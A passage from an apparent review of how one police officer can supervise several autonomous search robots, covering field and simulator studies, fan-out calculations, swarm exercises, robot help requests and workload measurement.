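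The researchers ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. Each course had ramps, narrow gaps and dead ends, and contained 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. An operator ran each course twice, with three robots in most missions and four in one pair of missions. In the supervised mission, the operator could redirect or drive the robots at any time. In the other mission, the operator launched the robots and could then only confirm or reject what they detected.

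Supervised teams spent 70% of mission time in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy. Teleoperation took up a small share, which the paper reports as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another without explaining the difference.

The supervised teams found 90 of 96 objects, and the paper reports 81 for the robots exploring alone. Its own mission tables add up to 79:

| Course | Operator | Supervised | Exploring alone |
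|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

The missing two are probably a rope and a helmet that the operator submitted just after time ran out in one of the autonomous missions. According to the text, they did not score. A robot had detected the rope 31 seconds before the deadline, but the operator didn't look at the picture until 43 seconds after the deadline.

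Supervised teams also covered about 11% more ground and travelled about 14% farther. They had two safety stops and the robots alone had three, although one of the three was a fall in which nobody pressed the stop. Five events in twelve missions are too few to show that supervision made the robots safer.

### One bad run

One pair of missions accounts for seven of the 11 extra objects. Without that pair, the supervised team leads by 76 to 72 out of 80. The supervised team won three pairs and tied three. If supervision made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favor the same team one time in four.

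In the mission that found only seven objects, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap on the way to part of the course. One robot got through but went no further because its software created no task on the far side. Another robot caught on temporary fencing, and a safety observer stopped it. The team found six objects in the first 12 and a half minutes, then nothing for almost 13 minutes. The operator, who could only watch, thought that briefly driving the robot or setting "a couple of waypoints" would have solved the problem at the gap.

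Robots exploring the same course alone later that day found 14 objects. Scores for robots alone ranged from 7 to 16, while no supervised team scored below 14. This suggests that a supervisor may help mainly by preventing an occasional very bad run, which matters a great deal in a search for one person. However, this evidence rests on a single bad run, and another set of six missions might have had none or three.

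### What the comparison leaves out

The two operators each had about 100 hours of experience with this system, so their results are weak evidence of how a police officer would do when using it for the third time. The supervised mission also always came first, so the operators had already seen the course and many of the objects when they reviewed detections in the second mission. That knowledge could have made reviewing faster and the work feel easier, although the robots explored without it.

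People confirmed detections in both kinds of mission, so the experiment compared directed with undirected exploration and did not test a search without people. In one supervised mission, the operator worked out an object's correct position from the map and thought this earned at least one point that the robots could not have scored alone. Some of the benefit therefore came from correcting reports, which a person could do without redirecting any robot.

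The operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher on the NASA-TLX when they could intervene than when they only reviewed pictures. One said that watching was less stressful because he didn't have to worry about making bad decisions, though it was frustrating not to help. Robinson and colleagues had no teleoperation-only condition, so the study can't show whether someone supervising three robots needs less effort or finds more than someone driving one.

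*I call shotgun!*, an earlier study of more than 100 novices doing a real-world search task, comes closer to that comparison. It compared driving a robot that assisted the driver with directing a robot that drove itself. Directing worked better, and people did best when they concentrated on the search and gave directions only occasionally. This supports supervision over driving, but the result is for a single robot, and the people who drove already had the robot's help.

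### Finding the mannequin sooner and looking at it later

Supervised teams detected their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for the robots alone. But the operators took longer to act on detections. They first looked at a picture an average of 1 minute 43 seconds after the robot's detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not direct the robots. They then took 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the report, compared with 31 seconds.

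According to the mission tables, supervised robots detected the mannequin about 54 seconds sooner on average than autonomous ones across all six pairs of missions, but the operators looked at it about 17 seconds later. In the first supervised mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator first looked at the picture almost 11 minutes into the mission and submitted it almost three minutes after that. In the matching autonomous mission, the robots took over four minutes to detect the mannequin, but the operator submitted it less than eight minutes into the mission.

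The operators had no particular reason to hurry, since a mannequin and a rope scored the same whenever they were found within the half hour. They probably reviewed pictures faster in the second missions partly because they knew the course. Still, a supervisor who is busy getting one robot through a gap isn't looking at the picture another robot has just sent, and in the dementia search that picture could show the man. A second person could review pictures if the department has anyone to spare.

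### Interventions that did harm

The operators said they intervened to save time, send robots to promising areas, get them through tight spaces, or have a second robot nearby in case the first failed. One admitted that "panic" about the remaining time made him switch to teleoperation. In another case, an operator was in a bad mood after earlier trouble with the robots, and he wasn't sure whether he intervened because of his mood or because the course was difficult.

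Interventions could also cause damage. During a cave run outside the twelve missions, the operators lost confidence in the autonomous software and took full manual control. One of them said that in doing so "we caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". The paper doesn't explain how the takeover caused the accident, but someone who takes the controls suddenly may have less information about the slope under a robot than its sensors provide.

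After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they would intervene less. In the last pair of missions, both teams found all 16 objects, but the robots alone detected their last one almost four minutes sooner. One operator said the robots "did exactly what I would have done". He had sometimes expected them to run out of time on a route they then finished quickly. Robinson and colleagues suggest letting new operators watch autonomous runs during training. This seems sensible if the runs include some failures, because a trainee who had seen only the last mission might have left the robots alone at the narrow gap too.

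### Novices and experienced users

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) tested 27 people with a simulator based on CSIRO's robot software. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in AI or robotics, and five were experienced. Each participant watched a single robot explore four tunnels and could place one waypoint per tunnel when the robot seemed to need help.

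Every participant saw the same recorded run until they intervened by setting a waypoint. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward both with and without the waypoint to see how much ground the robot would have covered. This is a cleaner test than the field study because it compares each intervention with what the robot would have done without it from a known starting point.

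Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Their interventions did not significantly increase the ground covered compared with leaving the robot alone, and some reduced it. Intermediate and experienced users did better than both the novices and the robot alone. Experienced users tended to wait longer and to place waypoints that pointed the robot away from the trouble. In one tunnel, the other users sent it into a narrow passage where it had difficulty.

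In another tunnel, the robot alone did better than people did on average. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Most of the others had already used their one intervention while the robot was doing well.

The novices' confidence did not indicate how well they performed. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate users 4.2. A commander choosing a supervisor from the officers on shift would therefore learn little by asking how confident they feel.

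These results need some caution because only five experienced users took part. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as coming from 108 different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Each person had only one intervention per tunnel, so nobody could correct a poor waypoint, as a real supervisor would. The participants had nothing else to do, whereas a police supervisor has other robots and a radio to attend to.

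### Weighing an intervention

One participant with some experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced user said of one intervention that the robot would probably have corrected itself if he or she "had been more patient".

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between a person and a machine by comparing expected values. Their method takes account of how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what those mistakes cost, and how common failures are. For a stuck robot, the comparison can be simpler. Count every loss in minutes of useful searching, and let:

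- r be the probability that the robot frees itself
- s be the probability that it gets free if the supervisor intervenes
- L be the minutes lost if it stays stuck
- c be the minutes lost elsewhere while the supervisor attends to it
- d be the expected loss from an intervention that does damage

Leaving the robot alone costs (1 − r)L on average. Intervening costs (1 − s)L + c + d. The supervisor should therefore intervene when

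(s − r) × L > c + d

The left side is the expected gain from intervening. It depends on how much better the supervisor is than the robot at solving the problem, so it can be negative when a novice supervises a capable robot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the creek robot stuck at the branch frees itself 70% of the time and would lose 10 minutes if it stayed stuck. An experienced supervisor frees it 90% of the time, so intervening saves 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average. But attending to the robot loses a minute elsewhere, and a 2% chance of rolling it over and losing its last 25 minutes adds half a minute to the expected loss. The total expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so intervening is just worthwhile. A novice who succeeds 75% of the time would save only half a minute on average and should leave the robot alone.

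The supervisor can also wait 30 seconds before deciding. A robot that is still stuck by then is probably in a worse position than most, so suppose its chance of freeing itself has fallen to 30%. With these numbers, the robot is still stuck after 30 seconds about 43% of the time. For an experienced supervisor, waiting and then intervening if necessary takes, on average, 0.5 + 0.43 × 2.5, or about 1.6 minutes.

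| Average minutes lost | Leave it alone | Act at once | Wait 30 seconds, then act if still stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced supervisor | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Novice | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Waiting is best for both, and the novice loses more by acting at once. How long to wait depends on the robot, and a department could estimate it by recording how long its robots usually take to free themselves. The loss from diverting the supervisor's attention, c, also changes from minute to minute. If the supervisor is on the phone with a bus driver who may have seen the man, c could easily be five minutes, and the robot should wait.

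The same rule applies to a robot that is moving but searching the wrong place. Here r is the chance that it reaches the right place by itself in time. Operators in the field study sometimes underestimated this chance. At the narrow gap, r was close to zero and L was a large part of the course, so even an intervention with significant drawbacks would have been worth it. But the problem was hard to notice, because a robot exploring elsewhere doesn't look stuck.

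A supervisor should intervene immediately when waiting could lead to a sudden and permanent loss, such as when a robot is sliding towards a creek. If a robot is frightening someone towards a road, the supervisor should stop it regardless of how much time the search would lose.

Research on swarms, large groups of robots that coordinate by simple rules, suggests another reason to wait before intervening. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, use "neglect benevolence" to mean that an operator sometimes needs to let a swarm settle before giving it a new command. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this happens in a class of mathematical models and showed how to calculate the best time for a command, because people are not good at estimating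 it. A supervisor who redirects one of three police robots while all three are still dividing up their tasks could cause a similar problem, even though three robots are not a swarm.

### Choosing which robot to help

When two robots need help at once, the supervisor has to decide which to help first. An operator in the field study gave priority to any robot that needed only about ten seconds of driving before it could work by itself again. He avoided longer takeovers because after grabbing the joystick "you can't do anything else".

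*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal method for choosing which robot the operator should help. For each robot, the software calculates the largest hypothetical penalty on using the operator's attention at which helping would still be worthwhile. The operator then helps the robot with the highest figure. A robot that is still moving can come first if it is about to enter a stretch where it is likely to fail.

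In simulations of robots crossing a city, this method came close to the best possible result for small teams. Helping any stuck robot, and choosing at random when there were too many, did worst of the methods tested. The model assumes that a stuck robot never frees itself, so r is always zero. But CSIRO's robots often did free themselves, and software built on that assumption would send a supervisor to them too soon. The model also requires each robot's chances of failure in advance, which a police department would not have for a creek that no robot had searched.

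### Robots that ask for help

An operator in the field study couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he got round to it and saw that it hadn't moved, so he wanted alerts. Most of the 27 people in the simulator study also preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice problems themselves. The preference seemed strongest among novices, though the difference between groups was not significant.

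*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of such requests with a real Spot robot outdoors. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions in random order while also checking pictures of objects it had detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it sent one whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, software trained on 134 simulated runs determined when it sent alerts.

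The trained software learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add, in effect estimating the two terms of (s − r). It asked for help most often when it predicted little progress alone and a large benefit from help.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed-rule alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
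| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants explored significantly more ground and had a lower workload with the learned alerts than with either alternative. They found alerts most useful when they were busy checking pictures, because the alerts reminded them to turn back to the robot. Neither trust in the robot nor the time from an alert to the robot's recovery differed significantly.

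This is the best evidence so far that a robot can reduce a supervisor's work by choosing when to alert them. The random order of the sessions also avoids one of the field study's main weaknesses. But the study used only one robot, and even the learned alerts came about once a minute. Three robots sending alerts at that rate would interrupt a supervisor roughly every 19 seconds. A sidewalk should cause fewer problems than a course with deliberate obstacles. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the case of several robots needing one person's attention.

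A supervisor who responds only to alerts can still overrule any robot at any time, but the software determines which problems the supervisor considers. The software in this test learned from how much ground the robots explored, which is a poor measure of whether a robot has searched properly. A robot with mud on its left camera can cover new ground at full speed, and this kind of software would not send an alert. The supervisor therefore still needs to check robots that haven't triggered alerts.

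## How many robots one person can supervise

How many robots one officer can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot can work without help and how long the officer takes to help it. Researchers at Brigham Young University expressed this as a formula in the early 2000s. Simulator studies have since suggested limits of up to about a dozen robots, and in a 2021 military exercise one person directed about a hundred.

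### Deriving fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its **neglect time**, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. **Interaction time** is how long the person must then attend to the robot before leaving it alone again. **Fan-out** is the estimated number of robots one person can keep working effectively. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) describes how to measure it.

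Suppose the creek robot works alone for 240 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. During those 240 seconds the supervisor can help eight other robots for 30 seconds each. With the creek robot, that makes nine:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 240 / 30 + 1 = 9

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo point out in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010) that the formula assumes the supervisor returns to each robot exactly when its performance reaches the lower limit and is never distracted. With nine robots, the supervisor in the example would be busy every second and would have no time to answer the radio.

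People also leave robots alone for less time than they could. A nervous supervisor who checks each robot after a minute gets a fan-out of 60 / 30 + 1 = 3, even if the robots could run unattended for four minutes. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older models predict too many robots partly because "neglect time" combines what the robot can do with how the person divides attention. In three experiments, a model that separated the two predicted fan-out more accurately.

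### Adding the time robots spend waiting

A robot that needs help may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the denominator. If robots wait an average of 30 seconds, the example becomes

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 240 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 5

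Cummings and Mitchell intend this as a more conservative upper limit than the original, and it is quite conservative, because a robot waiting its turn takes none of the supervisor's time. With nine robots that each wait 30 seconds, every robot would need help once in five minutes, for a total of 270 seconds of work in every 300. The supervisor could barely manage that, and each robot would spend a tenth of the search waiting. Five is therefore a sensible planning figure for a department that doesn't want its robots standing idle, though the system would still work with six.

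Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation where one person supervised four highly autonomous military drones. The drones flew preplanned routes, and the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, which would reduce a fan-out of nine to three. The drop was mainly due to operators not noticing that a drone needed them. It was still 36% in a highly automated version where operators only handled exceptions.

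Better automation lengthens neglect time, but it can also make supervisors slower to notice problems. Cummings and Mitchell explain that people lose situation awareness when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded.

### What an average hides

Utilisation is the share of time a person is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70%. That is a useful rule of thumb, but a supervisor whose average is below 70% can still have too much to do at times.

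Suppose an officer supervises five robots, and each needs 30 seconds of help once every five minutes. If the requests arrive a minute apart, no robot waits. If all five arrive together, the last robot waits two minutes and the average wait is one minute. The officer is busy for half of the five minutes in both cases, so a utilisation figure of 50% would not show how long the robots wait.

In a real search, requests are likely to arrive together. Rain may interfere with all the robots' sensors at once, or a sighting could send every robot towards the same busy street while the commander is asking questions.

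### From four robots to twelve

In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), people controlled four, eight or twelve robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved from four to eight robots but got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. The researchers considered this consistent with earlier evidence of a limit of eight to twelve robots under direct human control.

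*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* helps to explain the decline. The experiment used the same three team sizes, but some people both directed the robots' exploration and looked for victims, while others did only one of these tasks. With 12 robots, people doing both tasks found half as many victims as people who only looked for them. But those doing both explored about as well as people who only explored, which suggests that directing the robots took attention they needed to look for victims in the pictures. This is a good argument for automating exploration first, as CSIRO's team later did.

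These results come from a small group of researchers. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports the same rise and fall, but it shares authors with the 2008 paper and may well describe the same data. The limit is also specific to the robots of that time. Operators in these studies sent robots from waypoint to waypoint, and a robot that chooses its own destinations should need less help.

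*Investigating Human-Robot Teams* (Hong, Igharoro and colleagues, 2019) compared teleoperation with a semi-autonomous system in a 3D simulation with increasing numbers of robots. The semi-autonomous system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and shared information between the robots. Total exploration time increased with the number of robots in both modes, but significantly more slowly with the semi-autonomous system. Operators also had to do significantly less with that system, and the team performed significantly better.

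This simulation study compared driving several robots with supervising them, which CSIRO's field study did not do, and the results favor supervision. However, the researchers were testing a controller they had designed, and a simulation leaves out many of the faults that would take up a supervisor's time. Even with their controller, adding robots made exploration take longer.

### Two people and 24 robots

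A department could also have two officers share a larger fleet. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs of people controlled 24 simulated robots. Some pairs gave each person 12 robots, while others shared all 24, like call-centre staff who take whichever call comes next. The pairs who divided the robots searched slightly more ground but found no more victims than the pairs who shared them.

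Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), repeated the comparison with robots that planned their own routes. Their 48 participants worked in pairs. After 15 minutes of training, each pair did three 25-minute sessions, watching the robots' video for victims and marking them on a map. Sharing made no significant difference to the number of victims found, victims missed or errors, but people who shared reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX.

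Queueing theory explains why sharing robots can help. If each person has a separate set, one may have four requests waiting while the other has none. With a shared queue, whoever is free takes the next request. In pairs who shared the robots, the busier partner had a lower workload than in pairs who divided them, and the partners differed more in how many victims they found. Gao and colleagues think the stronger partner was probably taking on some of the weaker one's work. Pairs who shared also needed more coordination, talking for about three minutes a session, compared with less than one minute for the others.

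The participants spent much more time driving than the word "supervision" suggests. Those who each had 12 robots drove by hand for an average of about 19 of the 25 minutes, and those who shared robots did so for almost 18. A participant was therefore usually driving one robot while glancing at small pictures from the rest. When the divided pairs had no reminders to switch robots, an average of 103 seconds passed between a victim appearing on camera and the participant marking the map, a delay that a police department would probably not accept in a real search.

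Whetten and colleagues studied how a second person helps when the supervisor also has to answer a commander. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, while a simulated commander asked them a question every 12 or 13 seconds. The harder version had six robots looking for bombs inside buildings and eight clearing mines outside. Pairs cleared about 30 mines on average, barely more than the 28 people cleared alone. But each member of a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions and reported 27% less time pressure.

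Whetten and colleagues argue that operators need spare capacity, and that maximising fan-out, the number of robots per person, may not maximise what the team achieves. In a police search, spare capacity would let the supervisor listen to a relative who has just remembered something. A department that counted only robots per person would overlook this benefit and consider the second operator a waste.

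### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The largest numbers come from a November 2021 field exercise in DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. Teams sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, to gather intelligence and find and secure a target. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

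Their team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. A prepared mission plan sent out groups of robots in phases when the commander gave a signal. The commander could also order preset plays, such as surveying the outside of a building, and let the software choose nearby robots with suitable cameras. The robots planned their own routes. They were also inexpensive, at about $3,600 for a ground robot.

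The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, the team put 91 real robots in the launch area, and one commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and the game put many robots out of action, so far fewer than 103 real robots would have been moving at once. When the team put out 140 real robots two days later, two commanders shared them.

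Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and from the noise in the room. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so they took the estimate of visual workload from a model built for someone supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job was largely visual. They also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

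Over 12 shifts, four of them entirely simulated, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range. This is 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, so the paper also describes commanders as crossing the threshold "frequently".

The size of the fleet had little to do with the worst overloads. The longest, at 4 minutes 15 seconds, came while the team was restarting a failing system with only 30 simulated robots. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The highest single estimate came while the commander was trying to work out which robots were blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action.

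Picking robots one at a time was also hard work. One commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose, because it might launch a real drone near people instead of a simulated one. When position reports were at least half a minute late, he said, "We were flying blind." He still had full authority to give orders but no longer knew where the robots were.

Many other people kept the swarm working. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, and staff changed batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the game had disabled. Someone else ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. A team leader sometimes chose which plays to issue, and the experimenter relayed messages. Both commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload.

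The study's other limits all suggest that one police officer could supervise fewer robots. The two commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017. Printed tags represented people and objects, and the robots recognised them automatically, so the commander didn't have to review doubtful pictures. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable detection or live video could increase workload. They also didn't compare the swarm with a smaller one, so the exercise shows that one person can command a large fleet with plenty of support, but not how many of the robots were useful.

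### When the number of robots changes

A supervisor's fleet may shrink or grow during a search as batteries run down and robots return. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such changes. Thirty-four online participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

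Participants tended to rate their workload higher after a small reduction in drones, such as from 12 to 10, than when the previous clip also had 10. They tended to rate it lower after a small increase than when the number had stayed the same. Both patterns faded when the number changed by eight or more, but large increases reduced accuracy. Hunt and colleagues suggest that workload lingers after a small reduction and that a large change resets it.

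A simpler explanation is that people stayed close to the rating they had given a few seconds earlier, which would produce both patterns of small changes. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and handle new problems. The study is therefore weak evidence about police robots, but it raises the possibility that withdrawing one of four robots would not immediately relieve an overloaded supervisor.

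### Why the numbers don't conflict

The people in these studies were doing very different jobs:

| Study | Robots | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velagapudi and colleagues | 4, 8 or 12, simulated | Controlled the robots and looked for victims | Best performance with 8 |
| Gao and colleagues | 24 for two people, simulated | Looked for victims, mostly while steering a robot | Sharing lowered workload but found no more victims |
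| Adams and colleagues | About 100, real and simulated | Ordered plays for groups of robots | Overload in 3.1% of estimates |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24, simulated | Watched for a missing drone | Workload depended partly on the previous number |

How many robots one person can supervise depends on the task and on the robots' autonomy. Looking for a person in video takes much more attention than choosing which building a group should survey, and autonomy sets the neglect time. In the study of learned alerts, the Spot robot asked for help about once a minute on a course with deliberate obstacles. If each request had taken 20 seconds to handle, its fan-out would have been three.

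How long a robot can wait for its supervisor's attention depends on the consequences of failure. On a windy day at Fort Campbell, older drones began falling almost immediately after launch. The team could continue with the rest of its fleet, and the military training site had safety staff. A police team with three robots would lose a third of its fleet if one failed, possibly on a sidewalk full of people.

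"Supervise" also means different things in different studies. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, whose swarm commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm. A separate operator advised the commander, and an engineer looked after the swarm's health. Someone in that commander's role could be in charge of almost any number of robots.

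Perkins found that giving orders to groups allows larger teams but makes individual robots harder to observe and direct. A commander who sends 60 robots to survey a district has decided where to search but has probably not judged whether any particular robot searched its street properly. The OFFSET figure is the wrong one for a department that wants one officer to check each robot's findings and be able to stop it in time.

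### Measuring a department's own ratio

A department can estimate its own ratio, but it needs to test its robots with ordinary officers, at night and on the kind of ground they will search. For each robot, it should record:

- how long the robot can work before its searching, and not just its movement, becomes unacceptable
- how long officers actually leave it alone
- how long they take to understand and fix a problem
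- how long the robot waits for them to notice or become free, including the longest waits

It should also time everything else the supervisor does, especially checking pictures and talking to the commander. Suppose each robot needs 30 seconds of help after every 240 seconds of work, or about 6.7 minutes an hour. If it also sends six alerts an hour that take 45 seconds each to check, that adds 4.5 minutes. The radio takes up 15 minutes an hour however many robots there are. To stay at or below 70% utilisation, the supervisor can work for 42 minutes of each hour:

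(42 − 15) / (6.7 + 4.5) = 2.4

The officer can therefore supervise two of these robots, although their fan-out at the start of this section was nine. If someone else answers the radio, the result rises to 3.8, which rounds down to three robots. This is still an average, so the department would need to check what happens when several requests arrive together.

The department should next run searches for hidden volunteers with two, three and four robots, varying the order so that practice doesn't favor one fleet size. It should mainly measure how soon an officer confirms a find rather than when a robot photographs the volunteer. It should also count everyone involved, including whoever carries the robots and changes the batteries, because an officer on foot might have found the volunteer sooner.

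Some trials should include a lost radio link and a false sighting, since the longest overload at Fort Campbell came during a system failure. Others should have an actor step in front of one robot while two other robots are signaling for help. If the supervisor can't stop the first robot in time, the department needs fewer robots per officer or a safety stop that doesn't depend on the supervisor.

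## What lowers the operator's cognitive load

An officer could supervise more robots, or the same number more carefully, if each robot took less thought. Supervised autonomy helps by taking over the steering, but it also creates work that an officer driving a robot remotely doesn't have.

### Which work goes and which arrives

| Source of load | Driving one robot | Supervising three |
|---|---|---|
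| Steering | Constant | Only during takeovers |
| Remembering each robot's state | Little, because its video is always on screen | Position, task, battery and recent trouble for three robots |
| Switching between robots | None | A fresh start every time |
| Judging evidence | Watching live video | Checking alerts from all three, many of them false |
| Coordinating people | Telling the commander what the video shows | The same, plus sending officers to finds and stuck robots |
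| Waiting alertly for rare failures | Very little, because driving keeps the officer busy | Much of a quiet night |

Of the six sources of cognitive load, supervised autonomy clearly removes only steering, though that is a big one. The other five remain or grow, depending largely on the screens, the alerts and the number of robots.

Police already struggle with switching between video sources and handling evidence, even without robots. Before building their video system, Zhou and colleagues interviewed five police professionals, and four described following several video feeds at once as overwhelming. One detective said he could pull up four videos but couldn't "fully make sense of each one". Officers might search six or seven systems, each with its own login, to find out whether any camera had filmed an incident. They passed clips and notes to the next shift by email, text or word of mouth,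 and some of these updates got lost.

A robot fleet with its own screen and login would give operators one more system to manage. The participants wanted all their video on one map and one timeline. All five also preferred modest, accurate help to automation that might give them more to check.

### What each measure misses

On the NASA-TLX, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think the task went. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score. People usually fill it in after the task, so the score can miss a short period of very high load. Suppose a supervisor's load is 20 out of 100 for 50 minutes, then 90 for ten minutes while a robot slides towards a creek and the commander keeps calling. The average for the hour is about 32, which looks low.

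Another way to measure cognitive load is to give operators a second task, such as answering questions from a simulated commander. Slow or missed answers suggest that they have little attention to spare. This method can detect a brief rise in load as it happens, but the second task adds to the load, and an operator may answer every question promptly by ignoring the robots.

Physiological signals such as heart rate, breathing and pupil size can be measured without asking the operator questions. At Fort Campbell, researchers used them to find overloads lasting only a few minutes. However, a supervisor's heart rate also rises after a run to the car or at the news that the missing man has been seen on a railway line, and the signal alone doesn't show which part of the job is causing the overload.

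All of these measures can give a low reading either because the task is well designed or because the supervisor has stopped paying attention. To tell the two apart, a trainer can pause an exercise, cover the screens, and ask the supervisor where each robot is, what it is doing, and which areas nobody has searched. A low load is a good result if the answers are correct, but worse than a moderately high load if they are wrong.

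A lower workload score isn't always the aim. CSIRO's operators found the work more demanding when they could intervene, but their teams also located more objects. Studies of partly automated driving have had mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

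### A person in the robot's place

*Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue* (Bartlett, 2015) describes an experiment at Arizona State University that measured performance, awareness, trust and workload. In each of 20 pairs, one person played the robot and searched a damaged office building in the video game Minecraft. The other, the operator, sat behind a divider with a paper map and could not see the screen. The building had 18 rooms and 20 coloured boxes that stood for survivors or hazards, and the map contained deliberate errors.

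In the "remote" condition, only the operator had the map. The operator planned the search, and the person playing the robot acted only on explicit instructions. In the "intelligent" condition, both had the map, and the person playing the robot planned the search and used their own judgement. Each pair had 15 minutes.

| Average result | Remote | Intelligent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
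| Team score, out of 38 | 17.5 | 22.6 | Only after adjustment |
| Rooms the operator marked correctly, out of 18 | 6.6 | 9.0 | No |
| Operator's trust in the teammate | 3.04 | 3.13 | No |
| Operator's NASA-TLX score, out of 20 | 9.75 | 5.88 | Yes |
| Words the operator spoke | 938 | 231 | Yes |

The drop in operators' workload is the strongest result. The people playing the robot reported almost the same workload in both conditions (7.03 and 6.98), so the operators' load does not seem to have shifted to their teammates. Much of the reduction probably came from less talking, since an operator who dictates every step has to ask what is there, remember the answer and decide on the next move.

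The evidence on performance is weaker. The five-point difference became significant only after Bartlett adjusted for five other measures, four of them from the same short test of spatial ability. With ten pairs in each condition, a raw difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

*Human-robot teaming in urban search and rescue* (Bartlett and Cooke, 2015) reports higher operator awareness in the intelligent condition, but the thesis shows that this difference was not significant. Seven operators in the intelligent condition and four in the remote condition numbered the rooms on their maps. These operators marked an average of 9.7 rooms correctly, compared with 5.4 for the rest. Numbering the rooms, which costs much less than an intelligent robot, may have produced part of the benefit.

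Pairs also scored higher when more of their talk was about mismatches between the map and the building. This may mean that explaining a blocked route helps a team, or only that teams that explored more came across more blocked routes.

The remote condition differed from real teleoperation because the operator had no video and gave directions by voice. The "robot" in the other condition was a person, who could understand a half-finished sentence and notice a missing wall. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that delegating to a capable teammate takes less effort than dictating each move. It did not test what happens when the teammate fails.

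### The hardest moments and the least practice

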